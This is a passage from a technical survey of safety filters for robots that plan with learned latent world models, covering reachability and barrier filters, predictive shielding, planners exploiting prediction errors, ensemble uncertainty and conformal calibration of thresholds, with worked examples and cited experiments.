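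This method needs a list of all states. The latents in one of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's simulations consist of 544 numbers, so a grid with only ten values per number would have 10⁵⁴⁴ cells. They therefore use reinforcement learning. A critic network learns to estimate V, and for continuous actions an actor network learns the backup policy, which is trained to choose the action that leads to the highest value at the next step. Training takes place inside the world model. Each practice run starts from the latent of a recorded image and is short (25 predicted steps in one task), because long runs drift away from the data. The robot doesn't have to spill more sweets during training, but the recorded data must include some spills.

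Once trained, the filter works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera images into z, and the operator or task policy proposes an action.
2. The predictor estimates the next latent, ẑ.
3. The critic estimates V(ẑ). If the result is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action.

With an exact V, ε could be zero. Practitioners choose a positive number to allow for numerical errors and delays; Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm. The filter fails if the critic overestimates V. It also fails if the critic's estimate is right but the learned backup policy doesn't choose the action that would have saved the bag.

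Reinforcement learning also requires a change to the formula. For the spilled state it reads V = min{−1, V}, which every number from −1 down satisfies. To get a unique solution, researchers add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

Because of the discount, a state can be treated as recoverable when failure is unavoidable but distant. Suppose ℓ is 1 until the failure and −1 from then on. A state k steps before the failure has the value 1 − 2γᵏ, and it counts as recoverable when k is large enough to make this positive. That takes at least 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and at least 139 for γ = 0.995, which is about nine seconds for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

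### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first tested their filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The car's true state is just its position and heading, so they could compute V almost exactly on a grid and use it as the reference. They also trained a baseline filter by reinforcement learning on the true state. The latent filter, which received images and the heading, rated about 1% of the unsafe states as safe and 3% of the recoverable states as unsafe. The baseline's rates were 5% and 1%. From 250 recoverable starting states, the latent backup policy kept the car safe in 240 cases and the baseline in 246. An exact solution would have kept the car safe in all 250, so reinforcement learning failed in four cases even with perfect information about the state.

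In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Its task policy was trained with a penalty for toppled blocks, the soft constraint described in the previous section. As another baseline, the researchers used a filter that estimates the risk of a future violation using the same world model and classifier. They ran each method from 50 starting positions.

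| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty had not stopped the task policy from toppling the red blocks as it lifted the green one. The reachability filter prevented almost half of these accidents while still letting the robot lift the green block, but one run in five still ended with a toppled block. In one recorded accident, the value function flagged step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when they had fallen over.

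For the Skittles task, the world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs on a real robot arm, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. The researchers then deliberately trained a bad task policy by demonstrating unsafe lifts with a bag they had secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the filter is wide, from about 8% to 55%. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

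The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder treats the bags as similar while the predictor has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy later built a filter that also steers away from unfamiliar states.

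### A constraint the user can change

A reachability filter has its constraint built in, so engineers have to train a new classifier and a new V to enforce a different one. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image instead, such as a picture of chocolates on a part of the table that the robot should keep clear.

The encoder turns the picture into a latent z_c. Another network, the projector, maps both z_c and the current latent into a space where similar vectors represent similar object positions. The negative of the similarity between the two projected vectors replaces ℓ, and a state counts as a failure if this value is at or below a threshold δ. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the critic learns a value V(z; z_c) that depends on both latents. A new picture therefore requires no retraining.

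Agrawal and colleagues set δ by conformal calibration. They collect pairs of images that a user would consider alike, and choose δ so that a new pair of this kind falls within the failure set with a specified probability. This guarantee covers the similarity measure, but at run time the filter compares δ with V, and they assume that the critic's errors are negligible.

In tests on the simulated car with 50 different constraint pictures, the filter rated 8% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle. The two backup policies saved 92% and 91% of the recoverable starting states. Without the projector, the filter rated 48% of the unsafe states as safe, because similarity between the world model's raw latents is a poor indicator of how close the car is to the obstacle.

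On a real table, the robot replayed 30 sweeps towards regions that the pictures marked as forbidden. With the filter, the objects were inside the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Agrawal and colleagues also trained three fixed filters for three regions. None of these filters reacted to a new region between two of those three, but *AnySafe* recognised it from a picture.

The method works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data. The projector also learned from labels of object positions, so given a picture of crushed chocolates, the filter would keep chocolates away from the positions shown rather than avoid crushing them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works toward filters that take their constraints from language.

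### Control barrier functions

A filter that switches to its backup policy at the last moment can cause sudden movements, as *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) points out. The backup policy also ignores the task, so a robot may stay safe but get nothing done. Control barrier functions offer a gentler alternative. A barrier function B is a certificate, positive in a safe set and not positive in any failure state, for which every state s has some action a with

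B(f(s, a)) ≥ α·B(s)

The number α (0 ≤ α < 1) limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. With α = 0.8, the robot may lose at most 20% of its remaining margin in one step. Among actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposed action.

Suppose a cart is 10 metres from a wall and can stop instantly, and its operator wants to move it 3 metres per step. B is the distance to the wall. With α = 0.8, the filter allows 2 metres in the first step, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third, so the cart slows down smoothly. A proposed move of 1 metre would pass unchanged in all three steps. A switching filter would allow three full moves and then stop the cart abruptly, 1 metre from the wall.

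Finding a valid B is the hard part. The reachability value V can serve as one, at least within the recoverable set. V(s) is the smaller of ℓ(s) and the best next value, so the best next value is at least V(s). Some action therefore keeps V from decreasing, which is more than the inequality requires.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that the learned values in existing latent filters are poorly suited to this role, for two reasons. First, the output of a classifier trained on safe and failed examples jumps from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set. The resulting V is almost the same for every action until shortly before the failure, so it barely helps the filter choose between them. Second, the critic trains on the actions of the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag, so the critic's estimates are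 unreliable for the task policy's actions, which are the ones the filter has to check.

To fix the first problem, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues penalised steep changes in the classifier output during training. In a simulated car task, the largest jump in a single step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the classifier remained as accurate. They also prove that the steepness of V has an upper bound proportional to the steepness of ℓ. This bound shows that a smooth ℓ is enough to make V smooth, but it doesn't support their conclusion that a smooth ℓ is necessary. The proof also requires γ·L < 1, where L measures how quickly the dynamics drive neighbouring states apart. With the γ of 0.995 they used on the real robot, the condition allows neighbouring states to move apart by at most 0.5% per step. Contact between objects easily breaks this condition, and they acknowledge that it may not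 hold in learned latent spaces.

To address the second problem, they drew half of the critic's training runs from the task policy. They also had the critic score each action directly, without first predicting the next latent, so it could compare 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for 30 actions took 115 milliseconds.

In the car simulation, the task policy alone avoided collisions in 41% of runs. With the smoother classifier, both the switching filter and the barrier filter raised this to 100%, and the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average than the switching filter's. Part of that reduction comes from the choice of baseline, because the switching filter made larger corrections with the smoother classifier than with the older, steeper one. Compared with the switching filter that used the older classifier, the reduction is about 27%,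 although that filter kept only 97% of runs safe.

On the real arm, the researchers again used an open bag of Skittles. Their task policy had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grasp it, and they ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stayed safe but did not lift | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
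| Barrier, steep classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill but produced no additional successful lifts. The barrier filter with the smooth classifier often guided the arm to a safe grasp. From the position where the task policy always chose an unsafe grasp, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for switching. The filter stalled only from the position where the task policy varied between grasps. There, its corrections sometimes pushed the arm into situations that had not occurred in the policy's training, so the policy could not finish the lift. No spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

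### Predictive shielding

In model-predictive shielding, as Kim and colleagues describe it, engineers design a backup plan in advance, and the filter uses the world model to predict failures while the robot is running. This method needs neither a learned value function nor a learned backup policy. A typical shield runs the proposed action, followed by the backup plan, through the world model. If the predicted failure probability is too high at any step, the robot carries out the backup plan instead of the proposed action.

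Kim and colleagues obtain this probability from the classifier by treating ℓ as the log-odds of being safe. The failure probability is then 1/(1 + e^ℓ), which is 5% for ℓ = 3, 50% for ℓ = 0 and 73% for ℓ = −1. The classifier may be overconfident, so these percentages may not match the actual failure rate.

A shield can also miss a failure beyond its horizon. Suppose the bag from the table above is raised, the operator wants to pull, and the backup plan is to keep lowering. The three predicted states are tilting, sliding and spilled. A shield with a 50% failure threshold rejects the pull if it predicts three steps ahead, but accepts the pull if it predicts only two. Like the backup-based filters in the first section, a shield can be too cautious.

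*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) applied shielding to a learned latent model some years before the reachability filters above. Its shield offers approximate safety over a fixed number of predicted steps, and only to the extent that the model captures the real dynamics. When the shield blocks an action, engineers can reconstruct the predicted run that led to the decision, which is a practical advantage over a critic that outputs a single number.

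### What the proofs require

Each design has a worst-case guarantee if the state is known and the dynamics and failure set are exact. Reachability filters also need an exact value function V, and barrier filters need a valid barrier function B.

| Design | What it guarantees under these conditions |
|---|---|
| Reachability filter | From any recoverable state, the robot never fails. The filter overrides an action only if it would make failure unavoidable. |
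| Barrier filter | A robot that starts where B is positive never enters the failure set. An action that satisfies the inequality always exists, but the filter also corrects some actions that would not have led to failure. |
| Predictive shield | If the first backup plan is safe and every accepted one ends where the robot can remain safe, the robot always has a working backup. Otherwise the guarantee covers only the predicted steps. |

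A learned latent version meets none of these conditions. It replaces the state with the encoder's latent, and the dynamics and failure set with learned networks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can tell apart only what the encoder keeps. Reachability and barrier filters add a fourth approximation, the critic. A shield needs no critic, but it relies on the predictor over many steps at run time, while the other two need at most one step.

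The critic's error alone need not be large. Wang and colleagues describe reachability filters, trained by reinforcement learning, that kept a walking robot with a 36-dimensional state upright while people pulled hard on it. The combined effect of the errors is harder to judge. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy write that even a perfectly solved latent V would ensure only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They leave open how errors in one learned component affect the safety of the whole system.

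Some latent filters also replace the worst case with an average. If the world model predicts several possible next latents, the recursion in Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's filter uses the mean of their values. Suppose an action leads to a value of 1 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth. The mean is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so the action counts as safe even though the model predicts failure 10% of the time. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions or a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Either change makes the filter more cautious, but the filter still can't account for outcomes that the world model doesn't predict.

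## Prediction errors and planners that exploit them

Planners and filters both act on a world model's predictions, which are never exact. A small average error does not guarantee safety, because errors grow as the model feeds its own predictions back in, and because a planner that searches for the best predicted result tends to find plans whose danger the model underestimates.

### From one step to twenty

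Suppose the predictor f, given the correct current latent, misses the next latent by at most e. Its second prediction starts from a latent that is already off by up to e. If f stretches the distance between two latents by at most a factor L per step, the old error grows to at most L·e, and the second prediction adds a new error of up to e. Repeating this for H steps gives

error after H steps ≤ e·(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e·(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

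With e = 0.01, L = 1.1 and H = 20, the bound is about 0.57, or 57 times the one-step error. Suppose the planner accepts only plans whose predicted latents stay at least 0.5 away from every unsafe latent. That margin covers the first 18 steps, by which point the bound has grown to about 0.46. From step 19 on, the bound exceeds 0.5, so the real latent may be unsafe even if the predicted one kept the full margin.

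Halving e extends the covered horizon only from 18 steps to 25. The stretching factor L has a larger effect. With L = 0.9 the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan, while with L = 1.2 it could reach 1.9 by step 20. Contact between objects tends to make L large, since a millimetre can determine whether a gripper lifts a block or knocks it over.

The formula describes the worst case. Errors can partly cancel, and a robot that replans starts again from a fresh observation. But the formula is valid only if e holds for every latent and action in the plan. Engineers usually measure e on held-out recordings in which a person or an earlier policy chose the actions, and the planner chooses different ones.

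### Why a planner is worse off than a random user

Suppose a robot has 300 plans for melting the wax, and each plan has a true 10% risk of overheating it. The model's predicted risk for each plan is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%, independently of the others. If the robot picks a plan at random, the predicted risk is therefore 10% on average, which matches the true risk.

Suppose every plan has a true risk of 10%, and the predicted risks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0% and 20%. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. With N plans, the lowest prediction is on average 20%/(N + 1), because N random points divide an interval into N + 1 gaps of equal average length. That is 10% for one plan, 2% for nine and 0.07% for 300, but the true risk of the chosen plan is still 10%. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Even when predictions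 are unbiased for each option, the prediction for the option that looks best is too optimistic on average.

A hard constraint doesn't stop a planner from exploiting prediction errors. Suppose the planner may use only plans with a predicted risk below 1%, and the model wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 20. If a person proposes a single dangerous plan, the constraint blocks it 95% of the time. But if the planner considers 300 dangerous plans, about 15 pass, and if dangerous plans melt the wax faster than safe ones, the planner will choose one of those 15.

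Plans differ in their true risk, so a low predicted risk is usually due in part to low true risk. If true risks vary between plans with variance τ², and the model adds independent noise with variance σ², then on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the predicted difference between two plans is real. Early in a search, the candidates differ widely and this share is high. As the cross-entropy method concentrates on similar plans, τ² shrinks. If σ² doesn't shrink as fast, the share falls, and the method increasingly selects plans because of noise in their predictions.

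In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed 50 candidate plans from the same search round in a simulator to measure how much of a predicted cost difference between plans carried over to their true costs. In a navigation task called Wall, 85% carried over at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a network misjudge it, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. To find such plans, they ran planners on three published world models, DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM (the LeWorldModel from the first section), and executed the current plan after every round of the search.

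In Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the plans found by the cross-entropy method solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The table gives the number of problems that each planner solved in at least one round and the share of these that its final plan failed to solve. MPPI, another sampling method, weights candidate plans by their predicted cost.

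| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, two-joint arm | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% |
| LeWM, pushing a block | Cross-entropy | 178 | 8% |
| DINO-WM, point in a maze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0% |

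Seven of the thirteen combinations tested lost 14% or more of the problems, and the other six lost 8% or less. The rate was high in Wall because the published training data are inconsistent. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and had a normal error on held-out data, but it underestimates by half how far an action really moves the agent. The planner exploited this flaw by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

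These experiments had no safety constraint, so a failure means a missed goal. But a guardrail cost depends on the same predicted latents, so a search can also lower it by exploiting prediction errors. Replanning also hides the problem. The cross-entropy method solved 88% of the Wall problems when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds. A second plan can help an agent that missed a door, but it can't undo irreversible failures, such as a robot spilling a bag of sweets.

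Planners that use gradients may be more exposed to prediction errors. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared the distance to the goal that DINO-WM predicted with the distance reached in the simulator, over 50 runs in the point maze. The gap grew steadily during gradient descent but stayed close to zero for the cross-entropy method, which they describe as apparently more robust to model error. This agrees with Tian and colleagues, who found no lost problems for DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method in the point maze. The Wall results show that this combination is not as robust on every task.

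### Gaps in the training data

A world model hallucinates when its predictions look plausible but depart from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that this is mainly a problem of missing data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of hallucination:

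- The encoder misreads the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may place the agent and the goal correctly but reconstruct the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The predictor ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the robot does. A safety filter on such a model could not tell a dangerous action from the backup action.
- A longer prediction departs from physics, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

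Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent into an image, re-encodes it and measures how much the latent has changed. The second measures how unstable a prediction is while the model computes it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies with the random seed. On 9,000 held-out recordings, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the predicted video.

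The data behind these results were uneven, with 26% of the frames coming from the 20 largest tasks and only 0.7% from the 20 smallest. When Hansen and Wang sampled all tasks equally during further training, all three signals and the predicted videos improved. They then adapted the model to ten new tasks with 50 recorded runs per task. Planning with the unadapted model averaged a score of 0.276 out of 1. Adapting the model on runs where it was likely to hallucinate raised the score to 0.325, and adapting it on runs by human players raised it to 0.362. Adapting it on runs of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, so the choice of added data matters. These scores come from three test episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

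Poor coverage doesn't explain every failure. In Wall, the recordings contained wrong positions, and more recordings with the same fault would not have helped. The warning signals may also work less well on a planner's own plans than on recordings, because the search has already selected for predictions that look right. Tian and colleagues tried to separate adversarial plans from successful ones with several scores computed from the predicted latents. The best score reached 0.56 in Wall and 0.63 in the cube task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

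### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble, a set of predictors trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights, can greatly weaken the selection effect. In the example with the 1% limit, a single model passes a dangerous plan with probability 5%. If a plan must pass five models with independent errors, this probability falls to 0.05⁵, and the chance that any of the 300 plans passes is about 1 in 10,000. If the five models make identical errors, about 15 plans pass, the same as with a single model.

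Many planners penalise a plan a by the ensemble's disagreement about it, u(a), and minimise the predicted cost plus β·u(a). If β·u(a) is at least as large as the model's underestimate of the cost for every plan the search can reach, the true cost of the chosen plan cannot exceed its penalised score, despite the selection effect and however long the search runs. But disagreement captures only the errors that differ between members, so the condition can fail when members share an error.

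Suppose an ensemble's five members predict that the wax will peak at 70.8, 70.9, 71.0, 71.1 and 71.2 °C, but the robot is holding the heavy pan from the first section and the wax reaches 74 °C. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14 °C because all five members learned from thin pans, but they share an error of about 3 °C. The weight β on the standard deviation would have to be about 21 to cover that error, and the engineers could not work this out from the ensemble's output.

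Tian and colleagues tested a penalty on disagreement among five predictors in Wall. The penalty raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 61%, while the model retrained on corrected positions reached 82%. The penalty therefore helps even when a fault in the data affects the predictors, but it recovers only about half of the loss.

Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in Dreamer systems on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. Disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar regions of the latent space, where the ensemble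 members agree, attract the predictions even though the robot is actually in a different state. The models also predicted too much reward on average, perhaps because the familiar regions contained many successful runs. The evidence for the attraction is visual, and they present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

A planner that sums disagreement over the whole plan would still count the early warning, but one that checks only the final latent, or starts checking late, could miss it.

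### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A safety filter can use disagreement to avoid unfamiliar situations altogether. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, extended the reachability filter from the previous section in this way. They replace the classifier output ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where u is the ensemble's disagreement about the transition that led to z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ(z) = 2, ε = 0.5, u = 0.8 and κ = 1, the result is −0.3, and the filter treats the state as a failure although the classifier rates it as safe. As before, the value function carries this backwards, so the filter intervenes while the robot can still avoid unfamiliar territory.

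Each ensemble member predicts a probability distribution, so Seo and colleagues can separate disagreement between members from randomness that every member expects. They calibrate the threshold ε on familiar runs. This limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses unfamiliar dangers.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

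| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to the filter cut failures by a third and made it replace five times as many actions. Total uncertainty, which also counts expected randomness, prevented slightly more failures but often stopped the robot from finishing. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 runs in which a real robot arm had toppled a Jenga tower, and their filter again led to fewer failures than the version without disagreement.

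The design assumes that unfamiliar situations are dangerous and that familiar ones are predictable. Treating a safe but unfamiliar situation as dangerous restricts the robot unnecessarily, but the filter lets a dangerous action through when a familiar situation turns out to be unpredictable.

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal demonstrate the dangerous case, in which an ensemble is "confidently wrong" because its members agree on a wrong prediction. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The training data covered every position and steering action in the zone, so the ensemble's members disagreed about as much inside the zone as outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

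### Reacting to errors the robot can observe

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter uses recent differences to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction. It then searches this ball for the latent with the lowest safety value and switches to the backup policy if that value is too low. In the slippery zone, the differences rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

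Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The tests used 480 replayed runs with four filters under three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, Cao and Bansal's filter and the one by Seo and colleagues both prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. The replayed arm did not choose new actions after an intervention, so these runs provide little evidence about whether it could still have finished the task.

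The method only loosely bounds how often the observed error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the simulated arm experiment, the bound allows this in 30% of the steps plus 17 more, or 47 steps in a 100-step run. The bound holds with 95% probability, and only for runs like those used in calibration. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It works only if an error appears while the backup policy can still help. If the slippery zone had begun right next to the obstacle, the first large error could have come too late.

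The comparison can also miss errors. The encoder in this type of model infers the current latent from both the observation and the previous prediction, so a wrong prediction can influence the value it is checked against. An error in something the latent doesn't represent may not show up at all.

### Staying near the training data

Engineers can also restrict the planner to plans that resemble its training data. If the restriction works, the one-step error e measured on held-out recordings is a reasonable estimate of the error along the plan. This assumes that the recordings are correct, that the world has not changed since they were made, and that the engineers measure resemblance in the right way.

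Tian and colleagues tried the simplest version, limiting each action to the range found in the recordings. In Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. In the cube task, it stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Measuring the distance between the last predicted latent and the training data didn't help either, since adversarial plans end in predicted latents that look like real ones.

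Judging the latent and the action together helps a filter detect danger. In a car test by Seo and colleagues, the training runs never entered the forbidden area, so the filter could detect the danger only from unfamiliarity. A density estimate, which measures how common an input is in the training data, reached 77% accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe states) using only latents. Including the actions raised this to 92%, close to the 94% for ensemble disagreement.

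Tian and colleagues' remedy checks whether a plan's actions fit its predicted latents. A small network, trained on real transitions, estimates the total action between each pair of successive latents, and the planner penalizes plans whose total action differs from this estimate. Success rose from 39% to 76% in Wall and from 64% to 79% in the cube task. The check assumes that the total action can be inferred from two successive latents. This is less true of a robot arm driven by joint torques, where success rose only from 37% to 41%. The check also offered no significant benefit to planners that had rarely lost problems, and with JEPA-WM it lowered success in the block-pushing task from 67% to 52%.

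### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Another approach is to execute the planner's plans, record the outcomes and retrain the model on them. This reduces the model's error on the plans found so far. The approach depends on being able to execute those plans safely, and on the next search not finding new errors in the retrained model.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tested this approach with gradient-based planning. They executed the plans in a simulator, which avoids the danger but isn't available for most real tasks. Retraining did not improve the planner's performance, and they conclude that more data alone is not enough. *MEND* (2026) describes a variant for models already in use, in which a detector flags suspicious predictions and logs them for later retraining, so any errors it misses are left out of the log.

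Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which needs no simulator. They altered recorded latents and actions slightly, in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original next latent. Gradient-based planning then matched or outperformed the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. The training makes the predictor less sensitive to small changes, which should also reduce the factor L near the recorded data. But it assumes that small changes in the action have small effects. If a glass is near the edge of a table, a slightly harder push can knock it off, and a predictor trained to ignore small changes could fail to predict the fall.

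## Statistical calibration and robust planning

The filters in the previous sections intervene when a learned score crosses a threshold, which engineers often choose by hand. Conformal calibration computes the threshold from held-out examples instead. This limits the miss rate, the share of unsafe actions that a filter accepts, even if the classifier is poor. Conformal calibration can also bound prediction errors, so that a planner can allow for errors up to that bound.

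### A threshold from held-out unsafe actions

Suppose a classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses every action with a score of τ or more. To set τ, engineers collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training and score them. They choose an acceptable miss rate δ and compute

k = δ·(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number

The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of the n scores. A new unsafe action then gets past the filter with probability at most δ.

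The proof uses only the rank of the new action's score among the n calibration scores. If the new action is of the same kind as the calibration actions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below τ. At most k − 1 calibration scores are below τ, so an accepted score must be among the k lowest of all n + 1. The probability of ranking that low is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. The argument still holds with tied scores if ties are broken at random.

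For example, suppose four unsafe actions score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and δ is 0.2. Then k = 1 and τ = 0.3. The filter accepts a fifth unsafe action only if its score is the lowest of the five, which has probability 1/5.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* applies the method to a simulated ball in a maze with walls and one block. A hazard is an action that makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while it then brakes. The calibration set contains one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes. Hazards from the same episode resemble each other, so taking only one keeps the examples close to independent. With δ = 0.02, 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, so k = 11 and the threshold is the 11th smallest score. The exact bound is 11/599, or 1.84%. On new recordings, three filters calibrated this way accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of the hazards.

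The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Even a classifier that assigned random scores would meet the bound, but its filter would also refuse about 98% of safe actions. Calibration therefore compensates for a weak classifier by refusing more safe actions, and these refusals can become very frequent when safe and unsafe states share a latent.

The method also requires k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 49 examples for a miss rate of 2% and 999 for 0.1%.

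### What the average hides

This bound is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets and new unsafe actions, so a particular filter can do worse. With 598 examples and the 11th smallest score, about 35% of calibration sets produce a filter whose true miss rate is above 2%. Using the 7th smallest score instead reduces that share to below 5%, but the filter then refuses more actions.

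The average also covers all types of hazard together. One of the filters in the maze accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. It still met its bound because most hazards involved the walls, and it accepted few of those. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each type of hazard, but they have to know the types in advance and have at least 49 examples of each.

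A filter with a low miss rate can still let through a large share of unsafe actions among those it accepts if most proposals are unsafe. Suppose a filter accepts 2% of unsafe actions and 70% of safe ones. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, the filter accepts 2 unsafe and 630 safe actions out of 1,000 proposals, so about 0.3% of accepted actions are unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, it accepts 18 unsafe and 70 safe actions, so about 20% are unsafe.

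### From one step to a whole run

If the backup policy always keeps the robot in a recoverable state, the robot can leave the recoverable set only when the filter accepts a hazard. The probability that this happens within T steps is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. Engineers can keep the total to at most δ by calibrating each step at δ/T.

If δ = 0.05 is split evenly over T = 50 steps, each step may have a miss probability of only 0.001, so the calibration set needs at least 999 unsafe examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, and a single mislabelled example can determine it. A robot that acts five times a second completes 50 steps in ten seconds. An hour of operation at the same δ would require at least 359,999 unsafe examples.

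Adding up the error probabilities of the individual steps gives a valid bound even if the steps depend on each other, but it overstates the risk when errors cluster in a few runs. To bound prediction errors, engineers can instead score each recorded run by its largest error at any step. A new run then stays below the calibrated limit at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, 19 recorded runs are enough. Longer runs don't increase that number, but the recorded runs must be as long as the runs the bound has to cover.

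### When a planner chooses the actions

The proof requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank. This holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

A planner can easily break this assumption. The maze calibration data consist of random pushes, and the paper leaves planner-proposed actions to future work. A planner tends to pick plans whose danger the model underestimates, so its unsafe actions may well have lower danger scores than random unsafe actions. The filter also changes which states occur. When it brakes the ball beside the block, the next proposal starts with the ball at rest there, a state that may be rare in the calibration data. Changing the threshold would change these states, so the data engineers need to set the threshold depend on the threshold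 itself.

If every kind of unsafe action is at most w times as common among the planner's unsafe actions as among those in the calibration data, the bound on the miss rate rises from δ to w·δ. For w = 5, a bound of 2% becomes 10%. But engineers rarely know w, and no finite w exists if the planner proposes unsafe actions that the calibration data could never have contained.

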